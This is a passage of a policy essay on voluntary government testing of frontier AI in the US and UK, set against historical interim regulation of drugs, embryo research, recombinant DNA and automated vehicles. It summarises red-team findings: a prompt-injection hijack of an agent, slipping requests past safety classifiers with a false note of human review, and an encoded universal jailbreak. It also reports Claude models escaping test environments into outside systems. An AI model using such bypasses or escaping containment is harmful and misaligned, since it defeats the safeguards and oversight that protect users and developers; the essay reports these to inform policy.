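Developers often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have weaker safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers can then measure a model's raw ability, as AISI did with Zero Energy, and test the safeguards separately.

Testing safeguards well takes more help from the developer. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI described giving AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and letting it switch off some layers of protection. AISI could also read the reasoning of the automated monitors that watch for misuse. Unlike an ordinary attacker, who sees only that a request failed, AISI's testers could see which layer had stopped it and work on that layer alone, which probably saved them a lot of time.

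Developers usually keep the weights on their own computers and let testers query the model remotely. They also tend to withhold the training data and details of the model's design. Developers choose which version to provide and when, so testers may examine an early version and have little time to check the final one.

The developer gets the results and can act on them before launch. Agencies that join CAISI's tests through the TRAINS taskforce may also see the results, and the newer agreements allow testing in classified facilities. The public learns only what the government chooses to publish or what the developer includes in its system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model.

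As publicly described, the agreements don't let testers delay a release. If CAISI finds something alarming, it can tell the developer and warn other parts of the government. The developer may then fix the problem, postpone the release or go ahead with it. NIST describes the intended effect as "voluntary product improvements".

### Flaws that developers fixed

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, a respectable number for such a small team. Some were of advanced models that developers had not released. But a test can find nothing or come too late to matter, so cases in which a developer changed something are better evidence of what the agreements have achieved.

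The clearest American example is CAISI's 2025 testing of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and uses a computer on a customer's behalf. The testers found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them with a hijacking attack, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read. This combination let an attacker take over the agent's computer and pose as the customer on any website where the customer had logged in. It worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

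AISI focused on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Both institutes also attacked Anthropic's classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. According to Anthropic's account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found that they could get a request past the classifiers by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it. Anthropic patched that weakness. The testers also built a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests, by encoding the conversation so that the classifiers missed it. Anthropic redesigned its system of safeguards instead of patching that one weakness.

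These accounts come from the companies, which have an interest in showing that cooperation works. But they are specific and somewhat embarrassing, which makes them more believable. The government testers' contribution is harder to judge, since the developers' own teams or paid contractors might have found the same flaws later.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives rough evidence that universal jailbreaks were becoming harder to find, although AISI had found them in every system it had tested. Its experts took about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. AISI's reports to developers, the developers' own work and competition among them may all have contributed to this change.

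All these fixes concerned security holes or safeguards, which a company can often repair in days without giving up a launch. No developer is publicly known to have cancelled a release because a government tester found the model itself too capable.

CAISI also published studies of Chinese models, which it could test without an agreement because anyone can download them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports tests of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four American ones on 19 benchmarks in autumn 2025. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow instructions planted by an attacker. Buyers could use such data to choose a model, but CAISI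 published much less of it about the American models it tested under agreements.

### How well companies keep their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) is the most direct attempt to check whether companies kept their 2023 promises. It uses a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score what each of the 16 signatories had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was only a little over 50%.

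Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The researchers could score only public evidence, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail, so a zero doesn't mean that a company left its weights unguarded. The promises also matter less for signatories that are not frontier developers, such as Salesforce and Adobe. But the low scores do show that outsiders could not tell whether companies were keeping an important promise, which greatly weakens a scheme that relies on reputation.

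In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 of the frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies did not quantify the risk they would accept or say which model capabilities would make them pause development. A company that adopted the best practice among its competitors on each criterion would have scored 52%.

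That study graded written plans, so a careful company could score badly and a company that ignored its plan could score well. The standard was also demanding for a young industry. But vague plans make the Seoul promise hard to enforce even informally, because nobody can show that a company exceeded an intolerable level of risk if it never said what that level was.

A government tester could in principle fill part of this gap, because it sees things the public does not. But the agreements don't give CAISI or AISI the job of auditing companies' promises. Both bodies test models, and checking whether a company has secured its weights or followed its own framework largely requires examining the company itself.

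### The agreements of May 2026 and the June order

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued after the government renegotiated them to fit President Trump's AI policy, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI now had agreements with five leading American developers, though Meta was not among those it named. The announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering making developers clear new models with the government before releasing them.

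Trump decided against mandatory clearance. On June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) set up a second voluntary scheme. It covers only cyber capabilities, and security agencies lead it.

The order requires the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codebreaking, to work with the Treasury and the civilian cyber agency CISA on a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides after consulting other officials. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days. An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90.

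The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The order doesn't specify how long only the partners will have the model, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. It also doesn't specify what happens if the government finds a serious danger during its review. Developers don't have to join the scheme, and under one clause, nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

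Keeping the benchmark secret makes some sense, since a detailed public test of attack skills could give criminals ideas. But a developer may not know how close its model is to the threshold, and outside experts cannot check whether the threshold is sensible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It recommends that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

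The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could also miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the government defines covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short. The order also relied on existing budgets. It dealt only with cyberattacks, so it did not extend testing for biological or chemical dangers, which remained under CAISI's agreements.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

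The order gave CAISI no named role, although its parent body, NIST, was among the agencies to be consulted. Within about a week, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. The Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the White House had CAISI take down its May announcement of the three new agreements. The text is still public because a press-release service had copied it. CAISI continued to test models internally.

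Some officials thought that the order had created a new group to do what CAISI already did, and that Cairncross wanted more control over testing. OpenAI lobbied for CAISI to keep its powers. It may have found CAISI easy to work with, but it also had a commercial reason, because the alternative was a group of security agencies that might be quicker to delay a launch.

On June 30 a senator asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing where possible, according to Senator Budd's office (2026). In August, members of Congress were asking about the halt, the Associated Press reported. The order's main deadlines passed on August 1, but CAISI was still not publishing in November.

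Detailed descriptions of working attacks help attackers, which is a reason to keep some results secret but hardly justifies withholding everything. CAISI's DeepSeek study published scores and comparisons without explaining how to carry out an attack, and American buyers would presumably want the same figures for American models.

### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

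At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive requiring it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees and foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut both models down for everyone. The directive contained no detailed explanation of the security concern.

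The cause was apparently a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit code, including the small and cheap Haiku 4.5. If that is right, withdrawing Fable removed very little danger. The government has not published its own evidence, so outsiders have heard mainly the company's side.

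CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence. According to Transformer, which cites Politico, the officials who discussed the first response were Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the official in charge of export controls and three White House aides. CAISI's director at the time, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, after the models had gone offline. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore the models.

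CAISI was more useful when Anthropic fixed the problem. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could not publish its reports, so the public learned of its assessment from Anthropic.

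The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on June 30. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. The word "approve" seems inconsistent with an executive order issued four weeks earlier, which disclaimed any system of approvals.

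OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office had asked the company to stagger the launch, and it began with 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). Chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer. CAISI again had only a minor role.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* presents the limited launch as a short-term step and says this kind of process should not become the default, because it keeps good tools from people who need them, including defenders of computer networks. Altman's public complaint was narrower. He said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government choosing his customers.

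The objection has some merit. Choosing the first 20 organisations to use a model goes beyond testing whether it is dangerous, and it gives those organisations an advantage over their competitors. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials picked them for security reasons. But the staggered launch let defenders look for weaknesses before attackers had the same model, and OpenAI expected the limited access to last only weeks.

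### The August framework

The White House met the June order's deadline for finishing a voluntary framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the framework covers tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The White House did not release the document, the measures it would use or the start date for testing, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

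Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details of the White House's AI framework before officials briefed them in early August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor pointed out that a developer left out of the briefing would have to decide whether to join without being able to read the framework. Smaller and newer companies are most likely to be in that position.

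The secrecy also makes the framework almost impossible to assess. The public cannot tell how many developers have taken part or whether the reviews have changed anything. The White House could have kept the benchmark classified and still published who may apply, how long each step takes and who receives the result. Other areas of government often use classified facts within public procedures.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

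On September 29 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks that a frontier developer should have:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
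- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed. Microsoft, which had made an agreement with CAISI in May, did not.

The accord covers how a company controls its models during development, which the testing agreements mostly don't address. This had become urgent because Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents of their own. Testing a model shortly before release is too late to prevent such accidents.

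However, the accord is very weak as an obligation. It says that companies "should" take these steps and that turning them into law later may make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out that it contains no penalties and does not specify who picks the auditors or what standards they apply. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that some signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already committed to independent evaluation. The accord changed little for them. It was a larger change for the government, because Trump's officials had distrusted outside evaluators, and his former AI adviser David Sacks had dismissed their work as "pseudoscience".

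Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel agency. It has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to recommend how to oversee AI. Clayton has said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the force is considering mandatory incident reporting. But the force had no role in enforcing the accord when Trump announced it, as El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted.

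The force did get the companies to accept deadlines. At a meeting on December 3, 2026, the six companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. They are also to announce by that day how and when they will introduce technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls have to be in place by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then, in the White House's words, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

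Unlike the accord, the dates make it possible to catch a company that does nothing. Still, a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire a friendly auditor, give it limited access and keep the report private without breaking any of the published terms. Unless the government steps in, each company will settle for itself the details that its auditors' independence depends on. Judging those details would take expertise like CAISI's.

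### How voluntary the arrangements still are

On paper, all the American schemes are voluntary. A developer can legally refuse to sign an agreement with CAISI, skip the 30-day review and ignore the accord. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its staggered launch as voluntary, in contrast to what had happened to Anthropic.

But OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to suspend access to its two best models in a single evening. Any developer planning a launch that month had to consider that the department might do the same to it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. These controls exist to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, but in this case they also took the models away from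 American customers.

Anthropic's commitments are the hardest to call voluntary. According to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), Lutnick wrote in his letter lifting the controls that the company had agreed to work with the government on releases of Mythos, Fable "and future models". Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside them and significant computing power. It may well have offered some of this anyway, since it had worked with American testers for nearly two years and says it supports government power to block unsafe models. But it made these promises while Fable was offline or had only just been cleared to return, which gave it little room to refuse.

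Cooperation doesn't protect developers from the threat very reliably, either. Anthropic let government testers examine Fable before launch, then lost the model three days after releasing it. A developer might conclude that early testing gives officials time to raise objections privately, before customers depend on a model. It might also conclude that testing offers no protection and that good relations with the president's advisers matter more. The second conclusion would be bad for safety, because companies would put their effort into lobbying.

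The government's hold over developers has limits. Shutting down a popular product angers customers and business leaders, and in this case the administration retreated after 18 days. It would struggle to impose such shutdowns every month. Companies also have their own reasons to take part, such as free expert testing and a better defence if something goes wrong later.

Britain's experience shows that a government can get access without a threat of this kind. Developers let AISI test their models, and it has found flaws that they thought worth fixing. But others can take that access away, as the White House reportedly tried to do in September.

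The American arrangements are best described as legally voluntary but partly coerced in practice, and the pressure varies by company and by month. In one respect this is worse for developers than a compulsory test, because a law would have to specify what counts as passing. OpenAI asked for "a repeatable process for future model releases". Anthropic went further and asked for the rules to be written into strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

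## What happened in other fields when voluntary checks came before law?

Governments and scientists have used voluntary checks as a stopgap, with mixed results. In Britain, a voluntary scheme for new drugs lasted about eight years, and one for embryo research about six, before statutory licensing replaced them. American molecular biologists paused some of their experiments in 1974, but the rules that followed bound only researchers with federal money. American guidance on automated vehicles led to compulsory crash reports but not to a requirement for approval before sale. These cases help show what people learned in the interim and how much of it survived, but four well-known cases can't show how often voluntary schemes lead to law.

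### New drugs in Britain, 1963 to 1971

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women. At the end of 1961, it became known that the drug caused severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 children (Anderson, 2016, *Opportunities Missed, Warnings Ignored*). Many governments, including the US government, tightened their drug laws in response.

Britain had little drug law to tighten. Statutes covered some groups of drugs, such as opiates and antibiotics, but manufacturers took sole responsibility for selling most new drugs, according to The Spectator's *Living with Drugs*.

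In April 1963 ministers accepted a proposal for an independent Committee on Safety of Drugs. The committee would advise on whether each new drug's toxicity tests were adequate before a company tried it on patients, and whether its clinical trials were adequate before general sale. It would also collect reports of side effects afterwards. Hansard (1963), the official record of Parliament, gives the government's reasons for starting without a law. Ministers were already reviewing drug legislation, but the subject was large and complex and a bill would take time. They thought action on safety should not wait, and the industry had assured them that it would cooperate.

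Two members of the group that proposed the committee dissented. Sir Hugh Linstead, a member of Parliament, and a Mr Grosset argued that a voluntary scheme would not meet the need. The government published their objection alongside the main report.

The committee became known by the name of its chairman, Sir Derrick Dunlop, a former professor of therapeutics at Edinburgh. Its members were unpaid part-timers, mostly practising doctors. A small paid staff of "assessors", who were also doctors, did much of the daily work. Most of the assessors had worked in industry.

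The Spectator's *Red taping drugs* (1970) describes how a review worked. A company sent in everything it had on the drug's chemistry, its effects on the body and its toxicity in animals and humans. If an assessor found a weakness, he could telephone the company's medical director that day instead of waiting for the next meeting and sending an official letter. The final decision on whether a drug could go on sale took less than three months on average. The columnist, a former assistant editor of the British Medical Journal, thought that no other country with comparable controls was as fast. He also thought the committee had made no important mistake in its first seven years, but that is probably generous, because he was writing to defend it against a replacement he disliked.

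The committee judged whether the companies had tested properly and did not run its own laboratory tests, so a few experienced doctors could do the work part-time. AISI and CAISI have a harder job because they have to invent many of their tests and then run them.

Companies obeyed the committee even though it had no legal powers. According to The Spectator, they knew that defiance would force the government to legislate. That can't be the whole explanation, because ministers had said from the start that they were preparing legislation. Companies could hope to influence or delay the law, but hardly to avoid it. The medical profession had also promised to cooperate, and a company would have had trouble selling a drug that doctors knew the committee had not cleared.

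Compliance was good but not perfect. In July 1965 the health minister, Kenneth Robinson, told Parliament that five drugs from five manufacturers had apparently gone on sale without clearance. He attributed all five to misunderstandings. By then the committee had cleared three of the drugs, and the other two were off the market. Robinson refused to name the drugs or the companies (Hansard, 1965), so doctors could not find out whether they had prescribed one.

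The committee did not last, despite its success. Robinson had attacked the voluntary system when it was first proposed and, according to The Spectator, felt bound by that position once in office. Parliament passed the Medicines Act in October 1968. Licensing began nearly three years later, in 1971, so more than a third of the interim came after the law had passed.

The Act gave officials more power and more to check. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, explains that companies now needed a certificate to run a clinical trial and a licence to sell a new drug. They had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe. A new Medicines Division in the health department employed full-time scientists to review the companies' data.

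Licensing delayed some clinical trials. By 1980 the industry and university pharmacologists were complaining that strict trial rules were driving companies' development work abroad, and ministers proposed to revise the rules, according to Hansard (1980). A scheme of exemptions then cut the delays substantially. Hartley and Maynard (1982) went further and discussed returning to a voluntary scheme. The industry had founded the office that published their study, so it had an interest in the answer, but the complaint about trials evidently persuaded ministers.

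### Embryo research and IVF in Britain, 1985 to 1991

Louise Brown's birth in 1978 showed that in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, could produce a healthy child. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what the law should allow. The committee made 63 recommendations in 1984. According to Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here?*, the main ones included a statutory body to license both fertility treatment and embryo research, and a ban on research on embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation.

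Most speakers in Parliament's debates that autumn opposed any research on human embryos, which alarmed the scientists. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* quotes an internal memo from the Medical Research Council (MRC), which funds much of Britain's medical science, saying that the MRC's advisers had suggested joining with the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists to set up temporary voluntary licensing. The health minister, Norman Fowler, was worried about pressure for a moratorium and was thinking of asking the two bodies to do much the same.

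In December 1984 Enoch Powell, who had been health minister when the government created the Dunlop Committee, introduced a bill to ban the creation or use of embryos except to help a woman become pregnant. It passed its first major vote in February 1985 by 238 to 66, but ran out of time after its opponents made long speeches to prevent a final vote.

The MRC and the Royal College founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority in March 1985, according to AIM25's *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*, an archive catalogue. The authority licensed clinics that offered IVF and researchers who worked with eggs, sperm and embryos. Centres applied with details of their work, and members usually visited them before the authority decided.

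Researchers had to explain why they could not get the same information from other species. Their aim also had to be relevant to a clinical problem, such as infertility or genetic disease, as *Species Choice and Model Use* describes. Both requirements concern whether the research is worth doing, and no AI testing agreement is known to include a requirement of this kind.

It cost only £82,000 in its first year, according to Hansard (1986), and the MRC and the Royal College were to share the bill.

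Scientists complied mainly because they feared a ban, and a researcher who ignored the authority would have given Powell's supporters an example to use in arguing for one. The MRC also funded some of the work, which gave scientists another reason to comply. The threat of a ban had less effect on doctors who treated private patients or were sure of themselves. In *Rights, Restraints and Pragmatism*, an article on the law that followed, Montgomery mentions the authority's difficulties with practitioners confident enough to disregard their peers.

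The government moved slowly. It consulted again in December 1986, and 70% of responses supported a statutory authority like the one Warnock had proposed. It published its plans in 1987. In December 1988 the voluntary body changed its name to the Interim Licensing Authority, by which time a permanent one was widely expected. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in November 1990.

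The delay affected the law's content. Campaigners for embryo research had begun to stress preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), testing an embryo for an inherited disease before placing it in the womb. In an April 1985 poll, support for embryo research rose from 32% to 51% when people were asked about research that would help eliminate genetic diseases. In a January 1988 briefing for members of Parliament, the campaign group Progress gave five lines to fertility treatment and 28 to preventing disability. During the final debates, a team at Hammersmith Hospital in London announced that it had used PGD successfully.

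The history of PGD argues that the threat of a ban itself pushed scientists towards the technique. Its best evidence is a change in the views of the biologist Anne McLaren, a member of the Warnock committee. She called PGD a last resort in an article she submitted in July 1984, but by March 1985, a month after the vote on Powell's bill, she was writing that it was almost within reach. The timing is suggestive, though McLaren is only one scientist and could have changed her mind for other reasons.

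The government's bill gave members of Parliament two versions of the clause on embryo research, one banning it and the other allowing it under licence, and they chose licensing. Had they voted in 1985, they would very likely have chosen a ban. Supporters of the research thought the interim had worked as it should, because Parliament decided with better evidence of the benefits. Opponents could fairly reply that the voluntary authority had kept the research going until it was too useful to stop, the same process Collingridge described with the car.

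The new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), had nine months to prepare between the Act and August 1, 1991, when it took up its full powers. HFEA's *Chair's letter* (1991) shows how it avoided closing every clinic on that day. Clinics already offering treatment could carry on as if they had a licence, provided they applied by August 1, and the HFEA would decide on all applications within a year. The rules were stricter for research projects, which had to stop until the HFEA approved them unless they already had a licence from the interim authority.

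A voluntary licence therefore turned out to have legal value. Researchers who had joined the scheme kept working, while any who had not had to suspend their projects. The letter is dated only six weeks before the deadline, too late to encourage many people to join. A government that announced such a rule at the start would give companies a much better reason to take part.

### Recombinant DNA in the United States, 1974 to 1976

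Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s, researchers in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford were working on ways to do this with DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the alarm over this research to the work of two of Berg's graduate students. Janet Mertz's planned experiment led to a first safety conference at Asilomar, in California, in 1973. John Morrow's cloning work with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer then made the technique look more useful and more worrying.

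Nobody had been hurt. The trigger was the scientists' own fear of what they might create, along with doubts about who was doing the work. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* points out that many of those running the experiments were biochemists, who had less practice than microbiologists in handling dangerous organisms.

In 1974 Berg and other leading molecular biologists published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* asking colleagues to pause two types of experiment, which *Trust in Science* sets out. One would use self-copying DNA to give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to self-copying DNA. Everything else could continue. The scientists could be this precise because they knew which experiments frightened them and could describe them in advance. AI developers often can't do the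 same, because they learn what a model can do only after they have trained it.

No one inspected laboratories during the pause. The pause depended on a fairly small community whose members knew one another and would eventually have to publish their results. A scientist who broke it could not have taken credit for a discovery without admitting the violation.

The pause was the strictest part of the interim, and it lasted well under a year. The second Asilomar conference, on February 24–27, 1975, replaced it with containment matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. The scientists, lawyers, doctors and journalists who attended agreed that researchers should build containment into an experiment's design. They sorted experiments into classes, each with its own level of containment. The measures included physical ones, such as secure laboratories, and biological ones, such as using bacteria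 too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, then turned these principles into detailed guidelines through an expert committee and released them in 1976. The guidelines were binding on research that NIH paid for, according to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*, and other federal agencies adopted them too. A university laboratory that broke them could lose its grant. Private companies had no such grants to lose, so the guidelines influenced what they did but did not bind them.

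In the late 1970s, Congress considered bills that would have extended the NIH guidelines to private laboratories, but none became law. During the same years, NIH relaxed the guidelines as scientists came to understand the risks better. It exempted some kinds of experiments, cut duplicate reviews and let local institutions handle more of the work. Those changes presumably weakened the case for a statute.

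The episode comes closer than the other three to what Collingridge recommended. Scientists chose a cautious rule that they could easily reverse, learned more, and reversed much of it. But the rule was easy to reverse partly because it barely covered companies. If the experiments had proved as dangerous as some feared, the government would have had no general law to use against a private laboratory.

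### Automated vehicles in the United States, 2016 to 2021

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government does not approve a model before it goes on sale. Automated driving fitted this system badly because the standards contained little about software that replaces the driver. In September 2016 the Transportation Department published a policy asking developers for a safety assessment. When it revised the policy the next year, it called this assessment a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment.

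The self-assessment requires very little of a company. The company describes how it deals with a list of safety topics, and according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), it can use whatever format it considers appropriate. The department's stated aims include building public trust and giving companies a chance to showcase their approach. NHTSA indexes these documents on its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* page, which lists 26 companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Ford, with a warning that a listing is not a federal endorsement.

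Nobody outside the company did any checking. Taking part required little of a company and brought it some good publicity, which was reason enough to comply. NHTSA learned little about which vehicles were safe, because each company chose what to describe and the descriptions were hard to compare.

The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, petitioned in October 2018 to make the assessments compulsory. The carmakers' trade association, Auto Innovators, wanted to keep them voluntary. NHTSA has left them voluntary, but in 2021 it required companies to report more useful information.

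On June 29, 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. The order also covered "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. Jones Day's *Hands Off No More* (2021) counts 108 manufacturers and operators subject to the order, and says NHTSA would publish information from the reports and use it to ask companies for more. The self-assessments concern only systems more advanced than Level 2, so 26 out of 108 is not a participation rate.

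NHTSA's acting head, Steven Cliff, said the mandatory crash reports would give the agency data to identify safety problems quickly, according to Land Line's *NHTSA mandates crash reports from automated vehicle companies*. This implies that nearly five years of voluntary disclosure had not supplied that data.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) required no new law because it relies on the agency's existing power to demand information from manufacturers. NHTSA could presumably have issued a similar order in 2016, when there were fewer vehicles to report on and more to learn from each crash. The Center for Auto Safety (2021) welcomed the 2021 order as "an excellent initial approach". Companies still do not need approval to sell an automated vehicle that meets the federal standards.

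### The four cases compared

| Case | Voluntary period | Who did the checking | Why people complied | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs, Britain | 1963–1971 | Part-time doctors with a small paid staff | Legislation was on its way, and doctors supported the scheme | Licensing by statute |
| Embryo research and IVF, Britain | 1985–1991 | An authority founded by a research funder and a medical college | Fear of a ban | Licensing by statute |
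| Recombinant DNA, United States | 1974–1976 | Nobody formally; scientists relied on one another | Shared fear of an accident, and the need to publish | Binding conditions on federal research money, but no general law |
| Automated vehicles, United States | 2016–2021 | Nobody outside the company | Low cost and good publicity | Compulsory crash reports, but no approval before sale |

Both British schemes had an outside body that reviewed each drug or project and could refuse it. Licensing followed both, and the voluntary checks probably helped. By the time Parliament voted, companies and researchers were used to asking permission, and officials could see roughly what a licensing system would involve. But both governments had been considering legislation before the voluntary scheme began, so the checks may have made licensing easier without causing it.

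In the two British cases, the thalidomide disaster and the Warnock report had each prompted work on legislation, which continued even though the interim voluntary schemes were going fairly well. A government that plans to legislate only if a voluntary scheme fails is taking a different approach.

### What carried over into law

Dunlop was the most visible link between the voluntary and statutory systems. He agreed to chair the Medicines Commission, the new expert advisory body, and assured doctors that the statutory system could be as flexible as his committee had been. Companies already knew what evidence a reviewer would want. In the embryo case, the HFEA inherited the interim authority's experience and also let researchers keep using that authority's licences while it considered their applications.

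Most of the central standards came from outside the Voluntary Licensing Authority. Warnock's committee proposed the 14-day limit before the authority existed. The authority contributed by showing that clinics and laboratories could work under a licensing system. In the American case, by contrast, the central standard came from the interim period, when the Asilomar principle of matching containment to risk went into the NIH guidelines.

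Less helpful habits also carried over into licensing. The Dunlop Committee did not normally name the drugs that companies submitted. In 1972, a year after licensing began, ministers were still considering what to publish about the licences they granted, according to Hansard (1972). The new Medicines Division still judged drugs on data that the companies supplied. These habits kept the system cheap and relations friendly, but left outsiders little means of checking the companies or the officials.

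The most serious gap was that the Medicines Act's licensing reviews applied only to new drugs, so thousands of older ones stayed in use without further review. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* gives the example of Primodos, a hormone-based pregnancy test later suspected of harming unborn children. In 1975, after a European directive, Britain set up a committee to review the older drugs, and the committee finished in 1990. Some patients were therefore still taking drugs that no regulator had reviewed 27 years after the government decided that drug safety was urgent.

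The HFEA's register of fertility treatments begins in 1991, and its *Regulating fertility treatment* statement says it has no records of earlier ones. People conceived from donated eggs or sperm before then cannot use the register to learn about their origins. An interim body could have kept a central register at little cost, but nobody could properly create one afterwards.

Something similar happened with automated vehicles. Each company wrote its self-assessment as an essay in whatever form it liked, so the assessments couldn't serve as a baseline when standardised crash reports began in 2021. AI agencies could avoid this by recording their voluntary tests and developers' accidents in a consistent form from the beginning, even if they can't publish the records yet.

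### Where AI differs

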